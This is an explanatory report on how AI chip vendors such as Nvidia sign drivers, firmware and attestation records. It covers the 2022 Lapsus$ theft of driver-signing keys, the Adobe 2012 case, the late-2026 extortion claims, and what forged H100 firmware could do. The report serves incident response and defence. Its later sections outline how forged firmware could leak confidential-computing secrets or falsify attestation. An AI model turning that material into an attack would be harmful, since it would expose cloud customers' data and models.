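# What happens when an AI chip vendor's signing keys are stolen

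## Which keys a chip vendor holds and what each one vouches for

Companies that design AI chips, of which Nvidia is the largest, digitally sign much of what they ship, including the drivers that let an operating system use a chip, the firmware that runs on the chip's own control processors, and the records that identify each chip as genuine. Each company signs with a set of private keys, which are secret numbers that nobody outside the company should have. Each private key has a public counterpart that others use to check the signatures. Operating systems, the chips themselves and the customers of cloud data centres all rely on these checks.

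Someone who steals a signing key can forge the company's signature, and the forgery passes the same checks as the real one. Responders therefore have to work out which signed statements they can no longer trust, and this depends heavily on which key was stolen. For example, the theft of a driver key doesn't cast doubt on whether a chip in a data centre is genuine, and a key taken from inside one chip doesn't affect trust in any other chip.

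### Signatures, certificates and root keys

To sign a file, software computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can confirm that the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the file since. The check doesn't show who was using the private key or whether the file is safe.

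The checker also needs to know whose public key it has. It learns this from a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company, product or device. The key that signed the certificate must have its own certificate, and so on up a chain to a root key, which no higher key certifies. The checker trusts the root key because it already holds the public half, which is usually built into the operating system, the chip or the checking program.

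Nvidia's files of reference values make a good small example. A reference value is the hash that approved firmware should produce, and data-centre operators compare it with what their devices report. Nvidia (2025), in its guide to device attestation, sets out a three-level chain for these files: a root, an intermediate below it, and a signer for the particular product. An operator who downloads one file would check it roughly like this:

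1. The file contains a web address for the signer's certificate and a hash of that certificate. The operator downloads the certificate, hashes it and compares the two.
2. The operator uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the file.
3. The operator checks that the intermediate key signed the signer's certificate and that the root key signed the intermediate's.
4. The operator compares the root certificate with a copy obtained separately.

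The first step adds little protection, since a forger would write both the address and the hash. The last step provides most of it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of Nvidia's H100 chip, found that GPU verification software follows the same rule. It replaces the root certificate it receives with its own local copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.

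A thief who has the product signer's private key can sign a file that lists the hash of malicious firmware as approved. All four steps then succeed, because the signature is valid. A thief with the intermediate key could also certify new signers, and one with the root key could certify new intermediates.

### Secure boot, measurement and attestation

Chips also check signatures during secure boot, in which each stage of start-up runs the next only if its signature is valid. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100's start-up sequence, it begins with an external security chip (on boards that have one) and continues through three control processors inside the GPU. Both the external chip and permanent code in the first processor check that processor's firmware. The first processor then checks the initial firmware of the second, which checks the larger program that manages the GPU. Outsiders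 cannot observe some of the later hand-offs because they happen inside the chip, and the overall order comes from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum.

Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware off the chip, but it gives no evidence of this to anyone at a distance. Attestation provides that evidence. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes it as a way for one end of a connection to learn whether the other is in an intended operating state. The device measures its firmware and configuration by hashing them, then signs a report of the measurements. An H100 report has 64 measurement records. A verifier (the software or service that checks the report) compares them with the reference values. It also sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce, to include in the report so that nobody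 can pass off an old report as new.

The chip uses two internal keys to authenticate its attestation reports. The device identity key is unique to the chip, and the factory burns it into fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never reset. The chip derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The attestation key signs the reports, and the device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

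Secure boot checks whether the vendor signed the firmware, while attestation lets an outsider learn which firmware the chip loaded. An old version with a known flaw can still pass secure boot because the vendor signed it.

### The keys and their reach

The table lists the signing keys in this system. Nvidia's certificate documentation shows the level at which many of these keys act but gives no device counts, so the last column describes each key's reach without estimating the number of devices.

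| Key | What it signs | Who checks the signature | Devices that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system driver key | Drivers | The operating system, before it loads the driver | Any computer whose operating system accepts the certificate, with or without the vendor's chip |
| Firmware key | Firmware for the chip's control processors | The chip at start-up; on some boards a separate security chip as well | Every chip built to accept that key |
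| Device identity root | Certificates of the intermediates | Verifiers, against their own copy of the root | Every device whose chain ends at that root, often several product lines |
| Identity intermediates | Lower intermediates and device certificates | Verifiers | One product line, or one factory's output |
| Per-chip keys (device identity key and attestation key) | The attestation key's certificate; attestation reports | Verifiers | One |
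| Reference-value key | Files of approved measurements | Verifiers | Every device of the product that the files describe |
| Certificate-status key | Replies on whether a certificate is still good | Verifiers | Every device whose certificates it reports on |
| Verification-service key | Results of completed checks | Customers' software and other verification services | Every device whose users rely on the service |
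| Licence or command key (proposed) | Permission for a chip to keep computing | The chip | Every chip that holds the matching public key |

The identity keys in the table vary most in how many devices each one vouches for. Nvidia (2026) describes four levels for the security chip in one of its network switch units: a common root, an intermediate for that type of identity, several intermediates for each manufacturing facility, and a key in the device. Theft of the root key puts every device under it in doubt. Theft of a facility's intermediate key puts the devices certified with it in doubt, and theft of a device's key affects one machine.

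Nvidia also has more than one root. Its public certificate site lists a device identity root and a separate chain for reference values. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* describes another root, for the platform identity of a newer switch unit, with one product intermediate and four issuing certificates beneath it. A report that "the root key" has leaked is therefore incomplete until the specific root is identified.

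The vendor may not hold the per-chip keys at all. Nvidia (2026) states that in its GB200 switch units, only the attesting components can access and use their own private keys. If so, a thief inside the company's network would not find those keys there. The statement covers only those units, so for other products, and for any step in which a factory writes a secret into a chip, a responder would want to ask whether the factory kept a copy.

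The driver and firmware keys are easy to confuse because Nvidia typically bundles the H100's control firmware with its driver releases. The operating system checks the driver's signature, while the chip checks the firmware's. A thief with only a driver key, the kind that the hacking group Lapsus$ stole from Nvidia in 2022, could get malicious code into the kernel of any operating system that still accepts the key's certificate, but could not make the H100 accept altered firmware.

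Two of the keys sign replies to online requests. An Nvidia server uses the first to sign its replies when verification software checks whether each certificate in a chain is good, revoked or unknown. In the sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the signing key's certificate is specific to GH100, the processor in the H100, and the reply is valid for one day. A thief who had this key and could intercept the request could return "good" for a certificate that Nvidia had revoked. The other key belongs to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia, the service compares evidence from GPUs with reference values and issues a signed result, so customers don't have to run the check themselves. They can download the matching public key from the service.

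No chip today needs the last key in the table, the licence key, but several proposals for AI regulation would create it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the public half of the licence key into the chip's circuitry. The chip would then hold no secret to extract, so a thief would target the private half. Petrie assumes a million chips when sizing the scheme and suggests different keys for different batches. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the licence key as the governing authority, and on that view stealing the key would transfer power as well as breach security.

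### How each check rests on the one below

A cloud customer who wants to run a confidential model on someone else's servers never sees the firmware in those servers. The customer sees the top of a stack of signed statements:

1. The chip starts up. Permanent code checks the first firmware, and each stage checks the next. This layer depends on the firmware key.
2. The chip signs a report of its measurements. A verifier accepts it because the identity root stands behind the chip's key, and judges it by reference values that the vendor has also signed.
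3. The server combines reports from its parts. In Nvidia's GB200 switch unit, separate security chips sign measurements for the management controller, the processor's start-up firmware, the switch chips and a programmable logic chip. The management controller collects these, and the outside verifier deals only with the collector. Since the collector does not hold the parts' keys, it can withhold a report but cannot rewrite one.
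4. A service or customer for the data centre checks the processor's report and the GPU's together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation chain validates.

Some services, such as Intel's, add another layer of verification. Intel's service checks the report from Intel's processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, checks the signature on Nvidia's answer and includes that answer in its own result. Intel does not repeat the GPU check, and it issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

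Each layer relies on the one below it, so a false statement low in the stack can produce a false result at the top even though every signature is valid. If a thief forged a report from an H100, Nvidia's verification service would sign a favourable result, and so would Intel's. Theft near the top does less lasting harm to the evidence. Someone with the key to Nvidia's service can forge results, but the chips' own reports remain sound, and a customer who kept them can check them again without that service.

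A responder can use the separate entries in a GPU attestation result to work out which checks a stolen key affects. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists these entries, which include whether the signature on the report was valid, whether the nonce matched, the status of each certificate chain, whether the signatures on the reference-value files were valid, and whether the measurements matched. If a thief has the reference-value key, the last two entries are no longer reliable. The entries on the chip's identity and its own signature are still reliable, so the customer knows that a genuine chip reported the hashes and can compare them with a reference file saved before the theft. If the thief has an identity intermediate's key, the reference values are still reliable, but the report may not come from a real chip. If the thief has the service's key, the whole result is suspect, including the overall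 verdict.

### Stolen keys, stolen code and broken checks

A thief who steals a vendor's source code learns how its products work and may find flaws in them, but cannot sign anything unless the stolen files include a private key. Without a key, the theft leaves existing signatures as trustworthy as before, though it may help someone find a way around a signature check sooner.

A flaw in the signature check can let an attacker make the chip or operating system run something without a valid signature, even though the key is safe. Petrie's threat analysis treats such cases separately from key theft. An attacker might route work around the circuits that enforce the licence, disturb the chip's voltage so that it skips the check, or break the signature algorithm and forge licences mathematically. Someone who has stolen the key needs none of these methods, because they can issue unlimited valid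 licences that chips accept as designed. A vendor can repair some flawed checks with new code, but after a key theft it has to get every checker to stop accepting the old key.

The claims against Nvidia in late 2026 show why it matters early in an incident to distinguish stolen signing keys from other stolen data. On 3 December the ransomware group INC Ransom said that it had taken 650 GB of the company's data. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reproduced the group's list, which includes drivers, firmware and debugging materials, design files and product plans, but no signing keys. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reported that Nvidia, responding to a similar claim in November, said it had found "no indication" of a breach of its systems. It also reported doubts about whether the December data was new. Even if the December claim is true, the list describes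 a theft of documents and code. Evidence of a key theft would be a private key in the data, or a valid Nvidia signature on a file that Nvidia did not sign.

The word "key" can also mislead, because it covers login credentials as well as signing keys. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* concerns credentials for logging in to customers' virtual machines. An intruder with one of these keys could enter a customer's machine, which is serious for that customer, but could not sign a driver, a firmware image or an attestation report.

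## The 2022 Nvidia theft and how to tell which keys were taken

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and copied a large amount of data, including two private keys the company had used to sign Windows drivers. The keys' certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and malware with Nvidia's signature appeared within days. There is fairly good public evidence of which keys leaked, but much less to show that other keys did not.

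### From the intrusion to the first signed malware

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on 23 February. Its *Security Notice* (2022) said that it had hardened its network, engaged incident-response experts and notified law enforcement. TechCentral.ie's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack* relayed two early press reports. The Telegraph reported outages in e-mail and developer tools, and a Bloomberg source described the incident as a ransomware attack. Nvidia later said that it had no evidence of ransomware on its systems.

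Lapsus$, then little known, claimed responsibility soon afterwards. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (Constantin, 2022) dates the claim to 24 February, while TechCentral.ie dates it to 26 February. The group said it had had administrator access to several Nvidia systems for about a week and had taken 1 TB of data. It listed hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, internal tools and "everything about Falcon", a security technology built into Nvidia's GPUs, among the stolen data. Nvidia did not confirm the amount.

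The group first demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, and then that it make its drivers open source. Nvidia declined to engage, according to MyBroadband's *Nvidia data leaked online after hackers break in*, and the group began posting files, with the first part appearing on 28 February. Constantin reports that the group released 20 GB of data as proof. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reports that it also leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees.

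Lapsus$ also accused Nvidia of hacking back. Lapsus$ said someone acting for Nvidia had reached the virtual machine that held the stolen data and encrypted it, but that the group had already made a backup. TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022) noted that Nvidia did not comment on the allegation. Whether or not the account is true, a company that destroys one copy of a stolen private key cannot know whether others remain, because the key is a small file that is easy to copy.

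On 1 March Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information. It did not mention signing keys, which outsiders found in the released files. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, the 20 GB release contained two code-signing certificates, one valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that VeriSign, a commercial certificate authority, issued both certificates and that the security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to them.

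Most reports said that "certificates" had leaked, which understates the loss. A certificate is public, and signed drivers normally include a copy of theirs, so a thief gains nothing from the certificate alone. The leak mattered because it included the matching private keys, as proven by files that Nvidia had never made but whose signatures matched its certificates.

The first of these files appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). Constantin reports that researcher Florian Roth found signed copies of Mimikatz, which extracts passwords, and of a driver utility that attackers can use to hijack running programs. Another researcher, Mehmet Ergene, found more signed files, including a remote-access trojan.

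These files came from VirusTotal, where anyone can upload suspicious files for scanning, so they are weak evidence of how many people were attacked. Security researchers probably uploaded some of the signed samples, according to a BleepingComputer report summarised in Vumetric's *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (2022), although others looked like the work of criminals. Estimating the harm would require reports from infected machines, and the accounts from March 2022 include hardly any.

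### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

Drivers run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where malicious code can switch off security software. Windows therefore checks a driver's signature before loading it. For many years, a hardware company could get a signing certificate without sending its drivers to Microsoft. Geoff Chappell's *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* describes this arrangement, called cross-signing. A commercial certificate authority checked the company's identity and issued its certificate, and Microsoft issued a separate certificate to the authority. The driver's chain of certificates then led to a Microsoft root, even though Microsoft had vetted only the authority.

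Microsoft wanted to replace cross-signing by signing every new kernel driver itself, starting with the release of Windows 10 in July 2015. According to OSR (2015), a publisher for driver developers, cross-signing would still work if the certificate dated from before the release. Microsoft (2016) admitted that the new signing requirement had remained "only a policy statement" because neither its own systems nor the industry was ready. It then began to enforce the requirement on new installations of Windows 10 version 1607.

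The exceptions in Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* explain what happened in 2022. Windows 10 from version 1607 still permits a cross-signed driver in any of these cases:

- the owner upgraded the PC from an earlier release of Windows;
- Secure Boot, the PC's own version of the signature check at start-up, is off;
- the company's certificate dates from before 29 July 2015 and chains to an authority that Microsoft supports.

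Microsoft meant the last exception to keep existing drivers working. But it depends on the certificate's date, so a file that a thief signs in 2022 with a 2011 certificate also qualifies. Constantin, citing a conference talk by Demirkapi, reports that the driver check is one of several Windows security mechanisms that do not check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked. ThreatDown explains that a computer could stop working if its drivers became invalid on the day their certificate expired.

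Both certificates fell within this exception, which depends on when the authority issued the certificate. Nvidia's notice gives the start of the newer certificate's validity as 27 July 2015, and ThreatDown likewise found that it qualified by two days. The Register, in a report summarised in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), mistakenly used the expiry date instead, and so treated only the older certificate as a clear match because the newer one had expired after the cut-off.

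A second disagreement concerned which versions of Windows were at risk. Constantin wrote that the stolen keys could get malicious code into the kernel only on older systems, because Windows 10 from version 1607 with Secure Boot on requires an extended validation (EV) certificate, a type that authorities issue after stricter identity checks. But according to Microsoft's 2016 explanation, developers need an EV certificate to open an account on the portal where they submit drivers, and Windows does not require one to load them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* states that a certificate issued after the cut-off would need a timestamp. Under Microsoft's policy, however, a timestamp is not enough on new installations with Secure Boot on, where a driver signed with a later certificate needs Microsoft's own signature.

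Applying the policy to the stolen certificates gives the following results.

| Windows installation | What the signing policy requires | Driver signed with either stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Vista or 7, 32-bit | No signature | Passes, as would an unsigned driver |
| Vista or 7, 64-bit | A chain to a root that Windows trusts for drivers | Passes |
| 8, 8.1, or 10 before version 1607 | The same | Passes |
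| 10 from version 1607, upgraded from an earlier release | Cross-signing still permitted | Passes |
| 10 from version 1607, new installation, Secure Boot off | Cross-signing still permitted | Passes |
| 10 from version 1607, new installation, Secure Boot on | Microsoft's signature, or a certificate from before 29 July 2015 | Passes, through the exception |

The last row matters most because it covers the best-protected machines. Its result follows from the text of the policy, assuming that Microsoft supported VeriSign's chain. The Register made the same assumption about the older certificate. Neither Constantin nor ThreatDown describes a test on such a machine. A malicious driver that passes the signature check may still not run, because an antivirus program can recognise it and an attacker needs enough control of the computer to install it.

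Microsoft's current developer guidance says that Microsoft is now the only provider of production signatures for kernel drivers, and that cross-signing a kernel driver violates the rules of its trusted root programme. Those rules bind certificate authorities and honest developers, but they do not by themselves stop a computer from loading a driver that a thief has signed with an old key. Microsoft's policy page still listed the 2015 exception in late 2025. Anyone responding to a new theft of a driver key should check the policy for the exact Windows versions in use.

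### Why nobody simply switched the certificates off

Only the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it. According to ThreatDown, the authority usually does this by adding the certificate to a public list, and Windows then has to receive the change through an update. Authorities normally revoke only certificates that have not yet expired, and both of Nvidia's had expired. Neither ThreatDown nor Constantin reported that the authority had revoked either certificate. If Constantin is right about the driver check, adding the certificates to the public list alone would have had little effect on which drivers Windows loaded.

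Microsoft could have made Windows distrust the certificates directly. ThreatDown suggested that Microsoft might hesitate, because the same certificates were used to sign genuine Nvidia drivers. If Windows rejected everything signed with the older certificate, for example, it would block both the malware and a driver that Nvidia signed in 2013 for an old graphics card. A rule based on the signing date would separate the two, but only if each genuine driver carried a reliable record of when Nvidia signed it.

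Microsoft's public response in those first days left administrators to decide which Nvidia drivers to allow. David Weston, its vice president for operating-system security, explained on Twitter how to do this with Windows Defender Application Control, a feature that restricts which code a computer may run. Large organisations with staff who manage such policies could follow this advice, but home users probably could not. Roth and Ergene also published search rules so that security teams could find files signed with the two certificates.

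Nvidia advised customers to get its software only from legitimate sources and not to trust expired certificates. The first piece of advice is sensible. To follow the second, customers had to change their computers' settings, because Windows did not reject expired certificates for drivers as it should have.

### Firmware and identity keys

Nvidia confirmed the theft of passwords and proprietary information, and malware signed with two of its driver-signing keys proves that those keys were stolen too. No evidence from 2022 shows that Lapsus$ also obtained a key for signing GPU firmware or for certifying the identity of Nvidia's chips. The closest is the group's claim to have "everything about Falcon".

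The thieves made that claim while trying to extort the company, so they had reason to exaggerate. Taken literally, "everything" would include the keys that sign Falcon's firmware. But the group may have had only source code and design documents, which do not let anyone sign firmware. Constantin, who reported the phrase, did not report a firmware key among the released files.

The group's behaviour also fits the view that it did not steal Nvidia's firmware-signing keys. The group said its tool for defeating the mining limiter worked without replacing the GPU's firmware, so the tool doesn't show that the group could sign firmware. This is only weak evidence that it had no such key, since a group with a valuable key might prefer to sell it quietly.

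The 20 GB that Constantin describes, which included the two certificates, is about 2% of the 1 TB that the group claimed. Researchers could rule out other keys only in the files they had, and TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) reported that the group was threatening to release more. A responder who needed assurance about the firmware keys would have had to get it from Nvidia, which knew where it stored them and whether the intruders had reached those systems. Nvidia did not answer TechTarget's questions even about the certificates.

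It is therefore reasonable to believe that the firmware and identity keys stayed safe, but the public record does not establish it. The best evidence is that nobody has produced altered firmware, signed with a key from this theft, that an Nvidia chip accepts as genuine. This evidence is stronger after four years than it was in March 2022, because criminals used the driver keys almost at once. A careful thief could still have used a firmware key against a few targets and left no sample for researchers to find.

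### The questions to ask after a breach

Adobe faced a different kind of theft in 2012, when malicious files turned up with valid Adobe signatures. Brad Arkin, the company's head of product security, said the intruders had compromised one machine, moved from there to a software build server, and requested signatures from Adobe's signing service "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software" (SiliconANGLE, 2012). Adobe kept its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign on request and are built never to release the key. Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* (2012) reports that Adobe said it had confirmed the key had not left its module. Both statements rest on Adobe's own investigation, which was still under way when Arkin described it.

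The two cases would have looked the same to the malware's victims but were quite different for the companies. Comparing them suggests what a responder needs to find out.

The company first has to identify which key was stolen. If a private key is among leaked files, software can compute its public half and compare it with the company's certificates. If a forged file turns up, the certificate attached to it shows which key signed it. In 2022, ThreatDown published the serial numbers of the two Nvidia certificates, which were enough for administrators to search their own systems. If the only evidence is a thief's claim, the company can ask the thief to sign a short text that the company chooses. A correct signature proves that the thief could use the key at that moment, but a refusal proves nothing. Once the company knows which key was stolen, it can list the systems that accept its signatures.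 For the Nvidia keys, those were Windows computers, including many with no connection to AI.

The responder then has to establish whether the thief copied the key or only used it. Lapsus$ copied Nvidia's keys and published them, so anyone could sign with them on any computer, indefinitely, and Nvidia could not count the forgeries. By Adobe's account, it could stop new forgeries by shutting down its signing service, which it did, using an interim service during the investigation. If a signing service keeps a complete log of requests that the intruders could not alter, the company can also list every file they signed. Adobe identified two malicious utilities made up of three files, and said that the signed versions had come from a single source. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012) reported that F-Secure, a Finnish security company, checked its own data and found none of the signed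 files among its customers. Nobody could have given a similar assurance about Nvidia's keys once they were public.

Even if an intruder only used the signing service, the files signed before the shutdown remain valid, which is why Adobe had to revoke its certificate. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, announced that the revocation would take place on 4 October 2012 and apply to all software signed after 10 July 2012.

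The choice of 10 July shows why the responder must work out when the thief first had access. A revocation date that is too late leaves early forgeries valid, while one that is much too early invalidates years of the company's own software. Security Affairs observed that the date of the break-in at Adobe was unclear, and estimated that the intruders had been able to use the signed files for about three months. When the date of a break-in is unclear, it is safer to choose a revocation date well before the first known forgery, even though some genuine products will then need new signatures.

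The date of the theft was less useful in Nvidia's case. The group claimed about a week's access, which would put the copying in mid-February 2022, but Nvidia should have had no reason to sign anything with the newer certificate after it expired in July 2018, or with the older one after 2014. Any later signature must be a forgery. It is hard, though, to prove when a signature was made. An independent timestamping service can attest to the date, but a thief with a copied key can leave the timestamp out, and anyone can set a computer's clock back. The Windows exception did not depend on the signing date anyway.

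The disruption caused by distrusting a stolen key depends on what else is signed with it. Adobe had to issue a new certificate for all affected products, and Security Affairs asked how much Adobe software the compromised build server had signed. Nvidia's developers had used the stolen keys for both drivers and ordinary programs. If each product line had used its own key, Microsoft could have blocked one line's key without affecting the others.

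The responder should also ask what other software checks signatures, because some of it is easy to overlook. Constantin points out that companies use signatures to decide which programs their employees may run, and that some antivirus products treat a signature as weak evidence that a program is safe. A rule that allows anything signed by Nvidia could therefore admit a password-stealing tool that runs outside the kernel. Replacing the driver would not fix such a rule, so someone has to find and rewrite it.

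The company can often identify the key within hours from a leaked file or a forgery, but finding out how long an intruder had access may take weeks of work on server logs. It makes sense to treat the key as copied until the signing system's logs show otherwise, because wrongly assuming it is safe would let the thief keep signing.

### The extortion claims of late 2026

INC Ransom's claim of December 2026 followed one by The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that emerged in 2025. The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its leak site on 18 November with a countdown of about ten days, but at first it offered no files. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) quoted Cybernews researcher Aras Nazarovas, who warned that the group had previously exaggerated its claims, misidentified its victims and reused old data. Nvidia denied any breach of its own systems. TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is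 investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026) reported that the company said it was investigating a possible breach at a third party.

The countdown ended on 28 November, and the group released more samples and put the data up for auction. According to *勒索组织The Gentlemen拍卖英伟达机密数据，涉Vera、Rubin等四代AI平台* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the samples contained drawings of liquid-cooling parts for a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, connector specifications, pin layouts, supplier requirements and records of faulty shipments. One researcher thought the samples looked new. Nobody has independently confirmed that they are authentic or where they came from.

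Much of this material could have come from a supplier. On 6 October the same group had listed Jentech, a Taiwanese company that makes cooling parts for Nvidia's systems, and claimed to have more than 9 TB of its data. A maker of cooling parts has no use for Nvidia's signing keys, so data stolen only from such a company would be very unlikely to include any. The group insists that it entered Nvidia's own network, and as evidence it showed a screenshot that it said came from domain controllers (servers that manage user accounts) at Nvidia sites in five countries.

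INC Ransom backed its claim with 25 screenshots and set a 21-day deadline. The Register could not verify any of it, according to Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026). INC may have copied The Gentlemen's files, though it says its intrusion was new. Nvidia had not responded to INC's claim by 4 December. Its November denial responded to The Gentlemen's claim, so it does not establish whether INC got in separately.

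Neither group mentions signing keys in its description, but they could still have some. Lapsus$ didn't name any in its list either, as Constantin reported it, and its files contained two of Nvidia's keys. Searching the released data for private keys would give better evidence than the thieves' description of it. INC's files, if they are real, are the most worth searching, because the group lists drivers and debugging materials for the firmware of server management controllers. Engineers and suppliers exchange such packages, and somebody may have left a key in one by accident. Cybernews noted references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier, so a responder would also want to know whose keys sign the firmware, which might be the server manufacturer's.

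As of early December, no specific key is known to need revoking. Nobody has reported a forged Nvidia signature linked to either claim, and the reported files are design and business documents. Those files can't show whether an intruder used Nvidia's signing service without taking a key, as happened at Adobe. The screenshot of the domain controllers is the main reason to take that possibility seriously, since an intruder who controlled user accounts could pose as someone with permission to request signatures. Nvidia can check for this by comparing the signing service's log with the list of software it meant to release. The Gentlemen makes the unconfirmed claim that Nvidia knew of the intrusion by 2 November, so a prudent check would start well before that date.

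## What a stolen firmware-signing key allows

Nobody has shown that Lapsus$ or either of the 2026 groups took a key that signs Nvidia's firmware. Such a theft would be more serious than the one in 2022, because forged firmware runs on the GPU's own control processors, where the server's software cannot inspect it directly. A forged driver runs on the server's main processor, where security software can look for it. How much a thief could do with forged firmware depends on which part of the start-up sequence the key signs for, and on several conditions unrelated to the key.

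### The H100's start-up, stage by stage

The Nvidia engineer's forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, lists the three processors that start after the external chip: first the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), then the GPU System Processor (GSP), then SEC2.

Gu and colleagues identify the external chip as Microchip's CEC1736. According to the Nvidia engineer, it controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, including updates to that memory, and checks and loads the FSP's firmware. It can also report on itself and on the contents of the flash memory through a channel that bypasses the server's operating system. Public accounts do not establish whose key signs the external chip's own firmware. Someone who could forge that firmware would control what goes into the flash memory and what the chip reports about it. They might block a genuine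 update and report that it had succeeded. They could not run altered firmware on the FSP this way, because the FSP also checks its firmware itself.

The FSP runs that check from its boot ROM, which is permanent code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. On a board with an external chip, a forged FSP image therefore has to pass two checks. If the checks rely on different keys, a thief with only one of them would fail. The engineer called the firmware "doubly authenticated" but did not say whether the keys differ.

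The FSP's firmware is probably the most valuable image to forge. The FSP checks the next image in the sequence, and forged firmware could skip that check, so the thief would not need a key for the later stages. The FSP also handles requests to change the GPU's settings, and the Linux documentation gives memory error correction, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing as examples. Confidential computing is a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator, and forged FSP firmware might report that this mode was on when it was off.

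The GSP runs the program that initialises the GPU and manages its resources. To start it, the driver places the first of the GSP's two images in the server's memory and sends the FSP that image's address, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.

The FSP receives the public key in the same message as the image it verifies with that key. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign an image, so the signature check is useful only if the FSP also compares the public key with something it already holds. The Linux documentation does not describe that comparison. The FSP might hold a hash of Nvidia's key in its permanent code, in fuses or in its own updatable firmware, and the location affects whether Nvidia could replace the key after a theft.

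Forged GSP firmware could expose customers' data. Gu and colleagues found that in confidential-computing mode the GSP and the driver agree on a master secret and derive all the session keys from it: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU. Firmware that leaked the master secret would let an eavesdropper on the server decrypt everything the customer's virtual machine exchanged with the GPU, including model weights and prompts, while the connection looked normal to the customer.

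SEC2 decrypts and verifies data and commands that the customer sends. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that it also sets up the protected region of the GPU's memory and erases memory that customers no longer need. Forged SEC2 firmware could therefore copy data as it decrypts it, or skip the erasure so that the GPU's next user could read the previous user's data. Public information is most limited here, and outsiders can't confirm which processor checks SEC2's firmware or which key it uses.

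Accounts also differ on which processor signs attestation reports. Gu and colleagues note that an Nvidia conference talk assigned the job to the FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. The engineer on the forum said a separate part of the GSP's software signs the reports. The difference matters after a theft, because a thief who could forge only SEC2's firmware would reach the signing code under one of these accounts and might not under the others. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security because both lie inside the GPU's trusted boundary, which is reasonable as long as all the firmware is genuine.

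The sequence also changes between generations. On Ampere, the generation before the H100, SEC2 started first and loaded the GSP's program. For Blackwell, the generation after the H100, the Linux documentation describes the same route through the FSP as on the H100, but Gu and colleagues' reading of the driver suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP. A responder to a firmware key leak should therefore identify the key's chip generation before working out what the key controls.

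### What the thief needs besides the key

A thief who can sign a forged image still has to get it onto a machine. The FSP's firmware sits in flash memory on the board, so a forged version would have to get through the update process. The GSP's images are easier to replace because the driver supplies them. Someone with administrator control of a server could supply forged ones with the driver, although a clean installation of the driver would remove them.

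A criminal on the internet would find it hard to gain that control, though on Windows machines a stolen driver key of the kind that leaked in 2022 could help. A dishonest cloud operator already has it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the attackers that Nvidia's design assumes, who include malicious cloud administrators able to replace a GPU's firmware through tools on the server or through its management controller. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from these people, and it relies heavily on secure boot to do so. Customers who rent GPUs from someone they do not trust therefore have the most to lose from a stolen firmware key.

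The thief also has to know enough about the firmware to change it usefully, and Nvidia publishes little technical detail. When a developer asked on its forum, in *About CE and SEC2*, how the H100's decryption hardware works, the company replied, "we do not document these further". Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers, which software uses to operate the chip. In ordinary mode about 8% of them returned a value, but no public documentation explains what each register does.

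Writing new firmware from scratch would take a great deal of work. Someone with the signing key could instead change a small part of a genuine image and sign the result, and they would need to understand only that part. The GSP's firmware images ship with the driver, so anyone can get copies to study.

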